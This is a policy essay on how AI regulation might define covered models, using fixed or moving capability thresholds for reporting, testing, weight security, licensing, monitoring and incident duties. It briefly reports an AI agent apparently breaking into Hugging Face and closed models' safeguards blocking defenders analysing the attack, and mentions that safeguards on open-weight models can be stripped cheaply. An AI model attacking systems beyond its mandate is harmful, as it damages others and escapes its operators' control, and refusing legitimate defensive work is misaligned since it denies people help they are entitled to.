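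Defenders also cannot simply hand the work over to AI. David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials, argues that attackers can automate more easily because an attack either works or fails. Defenders seldom get such a clear signal, and a faulty repair can bring down the system it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Johnson reports that policymakers in the United States were dealing with outages that seemed to result partly from the widespread repair of flaws found with AI.

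Good practice may also become harder to achieve as open-weight models improve. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said Zero Energy was more secure than many real company networks, yet the two newest OpenAI models still got in. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the test does not show that the models could evade a competent security team. But if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Barry estimated, people may be able to download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027. Haigh advises repairing flaws within hours, which many organisations are far from managing.

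For cyberattack, the evidence that defences work is much stronger than the evidence that defenders will install them within the lag. A government could relax rules on a particular capability once most organisations were protected against it. It would have much weaker grounds for doing so just because a few months had passed since a closed model first had the capability.

### Defences against biological weapons

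Defences against biological threats generally take longer to put in place than software updates. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. AI may speed up the research, but most of these measures also require laboratories, factories, trained staff or new laws. Although Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually quickly, nearly 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first British authorisation of a vaccine, and distribution took much longer.

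In her 2025 essay, Toner thought the adaptation period had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Anthropic and OpenAI both began treating models as having reached their biological thresholds in the middle of that year. If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in biology, an open-weight model had probably matched the mid-2025 models by June 2026, which would have given defenders about a year to adapt.

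That estimate is uncertain. Both companies acted before they had proof that their models could help a novice make a weapon, and a high score on biology tasks is not proof of that. The lag may also differ between fields, and AISI warns that its cybersecurity results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. Even so, a year is enough time to write and distribute many software patches, but not to develop and stockpile drugs against pathogens that attackers have not yet chosen.

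It is also harder to find out whether biological defences work. Attackers probe computer networks every day, so defenders soon learn which measures fail. Biological attacks are very rare, and several years without one could mean that defences are strong or only that nobody capable has tried. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence agency MI6, said in December 2026 that the agency was tracking potentially catastrophic risks from the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. The warning indicates concern in government, but it is little evidence of how close anyone has come to developing such weapons.

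A defence that stops nearly every attempt may be good enough against cyberattacks on companies but not against biological attacks. Suppose defences stop 98% of both. If criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, and each success costs a company $1 million, the 20 that succeed cost $20 million. If someone attempts a biological attack once every ten years on average, and a success would kill a million people, the expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year.

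### A capability that stays dangerous

A capability does not become safer just because better models exist. If a model can break into a hospital's network in January, and the hospital changes nothing, the model can still do so in December. Wider access can increase the danger because more people can use the capability. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to cause severe harm. If a company gives 1,000 people access, it should expect 0.01 such users. If a million people download the model, there will be about ten, and nobody can revoke their access.

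A company that vets its customers may lower the first number further. AISI calls the risk from an open-weight release of a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

The cybersecurity evidence supports the premise about wider access. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups of attackers to use or adapt commercial and open models to increase their capabilities. Criminals and some state-backed groups have since done so. Russian hackers have been retraining open models for their own needs instead of developing models from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so the premise there rests on reasoning about how many people might want to cause harm and how much skill they now lack.

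Toner considers the objection that the hazard may not stay constant, because defenders can use better models against attackers who have only older ones. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and defenders did much the same when they searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. But a better model protects only the organisations that use it, and Chismon's account of why defence is hard to automate suggests that many will be slow to do so. Better models reduce the hazard only to the extent that they lead to changes in the target.

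A second objection is that, although the capability is still dangerous, this does not justify restricting models that have it. People can run open-weight models without sending private data to a company, adapt them to their own work and study their safety in ways that closed models do not allow. Fasano and colleagues add that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. A rule that blocks such a model deprives everyone it covers of these benefits, and it prevents harm only if attackers cannot easily get an equivalent.

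Once a dangerous capability is widely available, some restrictions would achieve nothing, such as a ban on an exact copy of a model that attackers already have. Regulation is easier to justify for a new model that is cheaper, runs on a smaller computer or has fewer safeguards, because each of these can bring in attackers who could not get the help they needed from the existing model. It is also easier to justify for biological weapons, where preventing even one additional attempt could save thousands of lives and defences take longer to build. How much a rule on downloadable models can prevent depends on whether governments can enforce it.

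## Which duties fit a moving line and which fit a fixed one

Whether a government can enforce a rule on a downloadable model depends on what the rule requires and of whom. A developer can report a model's test results at any time, but it can protect the weights from theft only while they are secret. The best definition of "frontier" also depends on the duty, because a duty meant to reveal what new models can do should cover different models from one meant to contain a danger officials already know about.

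### Six duties

Reporting to government suits a moving definition best. It gives officials early notice of new abilities, so it should cover the most capable models of the day, and it can end once officials understand a model and many others have overtaken it. Toner and Fist suggested that the law could make registration a condition of using, selling or buying a model, which would give legitimate developers a reason to report. This condition would also give a government some influence over foreign developers that want customers in its country. It would work less well for open-weight models, because a company can run an unregistered model on its own computers without anyone noticing. Officials can download and test such a model, but they would still need the developer to tell them how it was made.

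Reporting is a small burden on developers, so the band can be wide. If the rule uses a compute threshold, some developers will try to stay just under it. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

Testing before release needs both definitions. To discover abilities that nobody has foreseen, evaluators should give the leading models a wide range of tasks. To check for a known danger, such as building cyberattack tools, they should test every model that might have the ability, including models a year behind the leaders. The second kind of test is narrower and cheaper, so it is reasonable to ask many more developers to run it.

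Once a model's weights are public, tests can warn defenders but cannot prevent the release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Testers could start earlier with Kimi K3, because Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their first results on 23 July, although Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. A law could require every developer in its jurisdiction to allow a similar interval for testing before publishing weights, and let the regulator stop publication if the results are bad.

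The duty to protect weights from theft should follow a fixed definition, because a thief can do as much harm with a dangerous model that ranks twentieth as with one that ranks first. The duty should begin during training, since unreleased weights are also worth stealing. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought that security rules were closer to ready than rules on testing or risk management, because existing standards for secure software largely apply to models.

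The duty to guard a model's weights should last until anyone can download an equally dangerous model that is about as easy to use, because a thief then gains little by stealing the closed one. That could take five months or many years. Guarding the weights does not stop rivals from copying a model's abilities through its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers collected the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts.

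A duty to get permission before release is the most restrictive of the six, and it also calls for a fixed definition. Under a moving one, developers would need a licence for a harmless model that set a new record but not for a dangerous model that lagged behind it. A regulator can attach conditions to the release of a closed model and withdraw permission if the tests prove wrong, but it can't reverse the release of an open-weight model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, which is another reason to require them only for models likely to be dangerous.

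The duty to monitor users for misuse also fits a fixed definition, because people can misuse old models as well as new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had stopped several apparent attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Safeguards can also block honest users. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, in July 2026. The company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A monitoring rule should therefore include a quick way for defenders to prove who they are.

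The agent that attacked Hugging Face later turned out to be OpenAI's. If the duty to report an incident had depended on the attacking model's rank or abilities, Hugging Face could not have known at first whether it had to report. Victims should have to report based on how serious the incident is, whichever model caused it. Developers should also report accidents that happen while they train and test leading models, because outsiders may never notice these accidents and other developers can learn from them. A moving definition fits this duty on developers.

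| Duty | Definition that should trigger it | Reason | Does it work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | Moving, with a wide band | Officials know least about the newest models | Partly: officials can test the model but need the developer for details of its training |
| Testing before release | Moving for open-ended tests, fixed for known dangers | New abilities appear first in leading models, but followers acquire them later | Only as a warning to defenders |
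| Protecting weights | Fixed, until an equivalent is public | A stolen model's rank does not limit the harm | No |
| Permission to release | Fixed | Only likely danger justifies so strict a rule | No, though it can apply to later versions |
| Monitoring users | Fixed | People can misuse old models too | Only where a company hosts the model |
| Incident reporting | Moving for developers' accidents; none for victims | Victims may not know which model was involved | Yes, if victims and hosting companies report |

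### Limits of a fixed definition once a model has spread

A fixed definition can identify a dangerous open-weight model, but it gives a regulator no power over the copies people already have. The House committees compare Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace. Models are harder to trace than network equipment because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Replacing it later can take months. The committees have a reason to stress this problem because they want American businesses to depend less on Chinese models, but it applies to open-weight models from any country.

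The number of regulated parties can also grow very large. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If one in a thousand had a dangerous capability, a fixed definition would cover about 150 of them, and someone would first have to identify them. It would be more practical to hold the original developer responsible and exempt a derivative unless it adds a dangerous capability or makes an existing one cheaper or easier to use.

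Often the original developer is abroad. The US Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company, but Americans can still download its models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a country's rules should cover any model people there can use, because companies will comply to keep their customers. A government has less of this influence over a developer that gives its weights away, but it may still have some. The House committees report that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the developers evidently hope to earn money from those users.

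If foreign developers ignore a rule and domestic ones obey it, users may switch to the foreign models. Five Democratic senators raised a similar concern in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. They supported permanent testing of the most advanced American models but warned that opaque restrictions could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable. Many users have already switched. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026, Chinese laboratories' models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

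### The August 2026 decision on testing

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary testing programme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how much cyber capability a model needs to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not mention a model's rank or whether its weights are public, so the NSA could have chosen a fixed threshold that included open-weight models.

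On 4 August, White House officials described the resulting framework to AI companies in a closed meeting. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The Business Times reported that it would not cover any open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American press reports, said that American open-weight models were exempt and that the programme covered only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. These accounts are consistent, but they all come from unnamed sources. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News.

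If Xinhua's account is right, the government chose a moving definition. A closed model that can break into company networks would qualify this year, but a new model with the same ability might not in 2028. Xinhua adds that developers and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. It also says that exempt open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough.

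The government probably lost little information about Chinese models because of the exemption. The programme is voluntary, and a Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to American officials. CAISI also kept testing Chinese models outside the programme. It published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note, about three weeks after the weights were due to come out.

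The exemption is harder to defend for American open-weight models. Companies such as Meta and Nvidia could have taken part, and tests before release matter most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

### What governments can still do

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that if millions of people one day have the resources to build frontier models, governments might put more effort into regulating how people use the models and protecting society against dangerous uses. The same reasoning applies when millions of people can download a frontier model.

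A government can still place duties on companies that host open-weight models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Officials dropped the idea because they feared it would hold back innovation. No host can honestly guarantee security, so the order might have worked much like a ban. A narrower rule could require hosts of any model above a capability threshold, regardless of its country of origin, to watch for misuse and cut off attackers. A fixed definition would be practical here because one host may serve thousands of customers, though attackers could still use a foreign host or their own hardware.

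Cloud companies that rent out chips are harder to use in this way. Toner and Fist suggested that cloud companies check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing, which would help find companies training leading models. But someone renting eight chips to run Kimi K3 would be far below any threshold designed for training. A threshold of eight chips would catch that person but also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

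Laws on how AI is used apply whichever model a criminal chooses. Trump's June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on fraud, identity theft and hacking. Prosecutors don't need a definition of "frontier" for these cases, but the cases come after the harm, and many attackers are abroad or never identified.

Screening DNA orders can stop some biological attacks even after a model has helped design the pathogen, because the attacker may still need to buy synthetic DNA. The supplier can check who the customer is and compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms before making anything. This works whether the customer used a closed model or a private copy of an open one. But a customer can divide an order among several suppliers or find one that does not screen, and a new design may not closely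 resemble any known dangerous sequence. Screening therefore works much better if every supplier has to do it and suppliers can compare suspicious orders.

Governments can also help organisations repair software faster. The June order set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A moving definition helps here because defenders need the best current models before attackers have anything comparable.

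### A moving tier for reports and a fixed tier for safeguards

A law could use both a moving and a fixed definition, since different duties need different ones. Developers of the most capable models would have to report them and allow open-ended tests. Developers of any model with a listed dangerous capability would have to guard its weights, monitor its users and get permission before releasing it.

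Suppose the United States had passed such a law by early 2026, with a 12-month band for the moving tier. Anthropic finishes Claude Mythos Preview and reports it as one of the most capable models. In tests, it can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, which no earlier model could do. The regulator adds this ability to its list, with a description precise enough for other developers to test for it. Anthropic now has to guard the weights and restrict access, as it in fact chose to do. The same safeguards apply to other American companies' closed models when they reach that level.

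On 14 August, Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and, as Axios reported, holds back the weights for two weeks. The model belongs in both tiers, but Z.ai is in China and can ignore the duties attached to them. The regulator can still use the two weeks to warn software makers and tell American hosts they must monitor anyone who uses GLM-5.3 on their servers. An American developer with the same model would need permission to publish the weights and would probably not get it.

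After Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody can monitor people who run it privately. The regulator can then relax Anthropic's duty to guard the Mythos weights, unless Mythos is much more reliable than GLM-5.3 or has another listed capability that no open-weight model has. Anthropic's duty to monitor its customers should last longer than its duty to guard the weights, because criminals still pay for illicit access to closed models.

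In 2027, Mythos falls more than a year behind the leaders and leaves the moving tier. The reports end, but the safeguards continue. Little is lost by ending the reports, because the government already knows what Mythos can do.

Suppose that in early 2028 an American company wants to publish a free model that can build the same tools while running on a home computer. The model is too far behind the leaders for the moving tier, but the company still needs permission under the fixed tier. If most organisations still take weeks to repair serious flaws, the regulator should refuse, because the model would make the tools available to attackers who cannot run GLM-5.3 or afford to rent the chips for it. If most organisations are well protected by then, the regulator can take the capability off the list, which ends the safeguards for every model that has no other listed capability.

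This design depends on the regulator adding to its list quickly. If the regulator takes a year to list a capability that open-weight developers reach in five months, the safeguards arrive too late. The design also depends on new dangers appearing first in the leading general models. If a narrow biological model were the first to have a dangerous capability, neither tier would cover it until somebody discovered the danger another way.

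### Regulating only models above the best one shown to be safe

Anderljung and colleagues also combine the two definitions. They suggest exempting every model that is not expected to outperform the best model shown to be safe.

Suppose the best model shown to be safe scores 60 on some general test. A planned model expected to score 58 is exempt from safety testing, but one expected to score 65 has to be tested. If it passes, the ceiling for exemption rises to 65. If the next model scores 72 and tests show it can build attack tools, the ceiling stays at 65. If a later model scores 69 and passes, the ceiling rises to 69.

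The ceiling moves with progress until someone finds a dangerous model. After that, it can approach 72 but not pass it. The regulator does not need to know beforehand where the danger begins. Developers of ordinary models also benefit, because each successful test can exempt everyone below the new ceiling.

The method relies on a single general score, and danger does not always rise with that score. A model that scores 55 overall would be exempt even if its skill at biology made it dangerous. Separate ceilings for biology and cyberattack would help, though the regulator would then need to know which fields to measure. The regulator would also have to predict whether a planned model will outperform a safe one. This requires separating trivial differences in training from important ones, using information that developers may want to keep secret.

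A model can also lose its safe status. Suppose the model that scored 65 has open weights, and a year later someone writes software that lets it build attack tools. The ceiling then has to fall below 65, but developers may by then have published, without any tests, dozens of models that scored between 60 and 65. The same software may make some of those dangerous too. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the exemption for open-weight models well below the ceiling, but their developers would then have to run more tests.

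### Leaving the threshold to an agency

A legislature could describe the danger in a statute and let an agency set the threshold. The June executive order gives the NSA a similar task for its voluntary programme. The NSA's tests are classified, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on them. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, but outsiders cannot check the answer. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part.

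Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, according to The Straits Times. This is a good objection to putting detailed technical conditions in a statute. It is weaker against a rule covering any model that can build complete attack tools, because the agency would need to update the tests but not the rule.

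Agencies can be slow too. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. By comparison, open-weight models took about five months to match Mythos's ability to build attack tools. Congress could shorten the process by statute, and agencies can skip parts of it for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted exports of advanced chips.

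Courts may also overrule the agency. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Institute for Law & AI's paper gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a court would probably decide for itself what "small" meant.

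The everyday sense of "frontier" could cause the same trouble for an agency that applied a statute to a model two years behind the leaders. Congress can largely avoid this by expressly authorising the agency to define the term, and by stating that coverage depends on a model's dangerous capabilities rather than its rank. Such clear guidance would also help if the Supreme Court set stricter limits on the power Congress may delegate.

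The agency also needs stable leadership and expert staff. Straight Arrow News reported in July 2026 that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, whose predecessor had lasted four days, had resigned after three months.

### Rules for large developers

If a law applies to developers above a certain size or level of spending, the regulator does not have to classify every model. This approach suits duties that concern a whole company, such as securing its computers, protecting whistleblowers and having outside auditors. It also covers models the company uses only internally.

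Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026. Each participating company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the work. A compulsory version would need a test for which companies it covered. Spending on AI research would be a reasonable test, because the biggest spenders are usually the first to reach new capabilities.

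Such a rule works roughly like a moving definition and misses followers for the same reason. A small company can start from published weights and spend very little. The House committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars of computing. A company in financial trouble might also shrink below the threshold while customers are still using its dangerous models, just when it is tempted to cut security spending. Company-wide duties can reasonably depend on size, but the duties to guard a dangerous model and get permission to release it should apply to developers of any size.

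### Scheduled open releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, proposes giving leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

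The plan's release schedule depends on time and its evaluation depends on danger, so it combines elements of both definitions. Developers could plan around regular American releases and would have less reason to choose Chinese models. An open-weight model can also resist manipulation. The Manhattan Institute cites a CAISI study in which OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, although anyone with the weights could remove its refusals.

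The plan works only if some models are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models can exist but that the range may be narrow. In cybersecurity, there may already be no model that meets all three conditions. GLM-5.3 can build complete attack tools, and an American model that matched it overall probably could too. Under a fixed threshold, evaluators would have to block that model or require the laboratory to weaken its hacking skills, which might also make it worse at ordinary programming. If they compared it with models already available, they might approve it, but they would then have to check that a series of such approvals did not gradually raise the overall risk.

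A company could also decline the bargain and keep its older models closed if it expected to lose more from giving them away than it would gain from antitrust protection. The schedule would then apply only to the companies with the least to lose from it.
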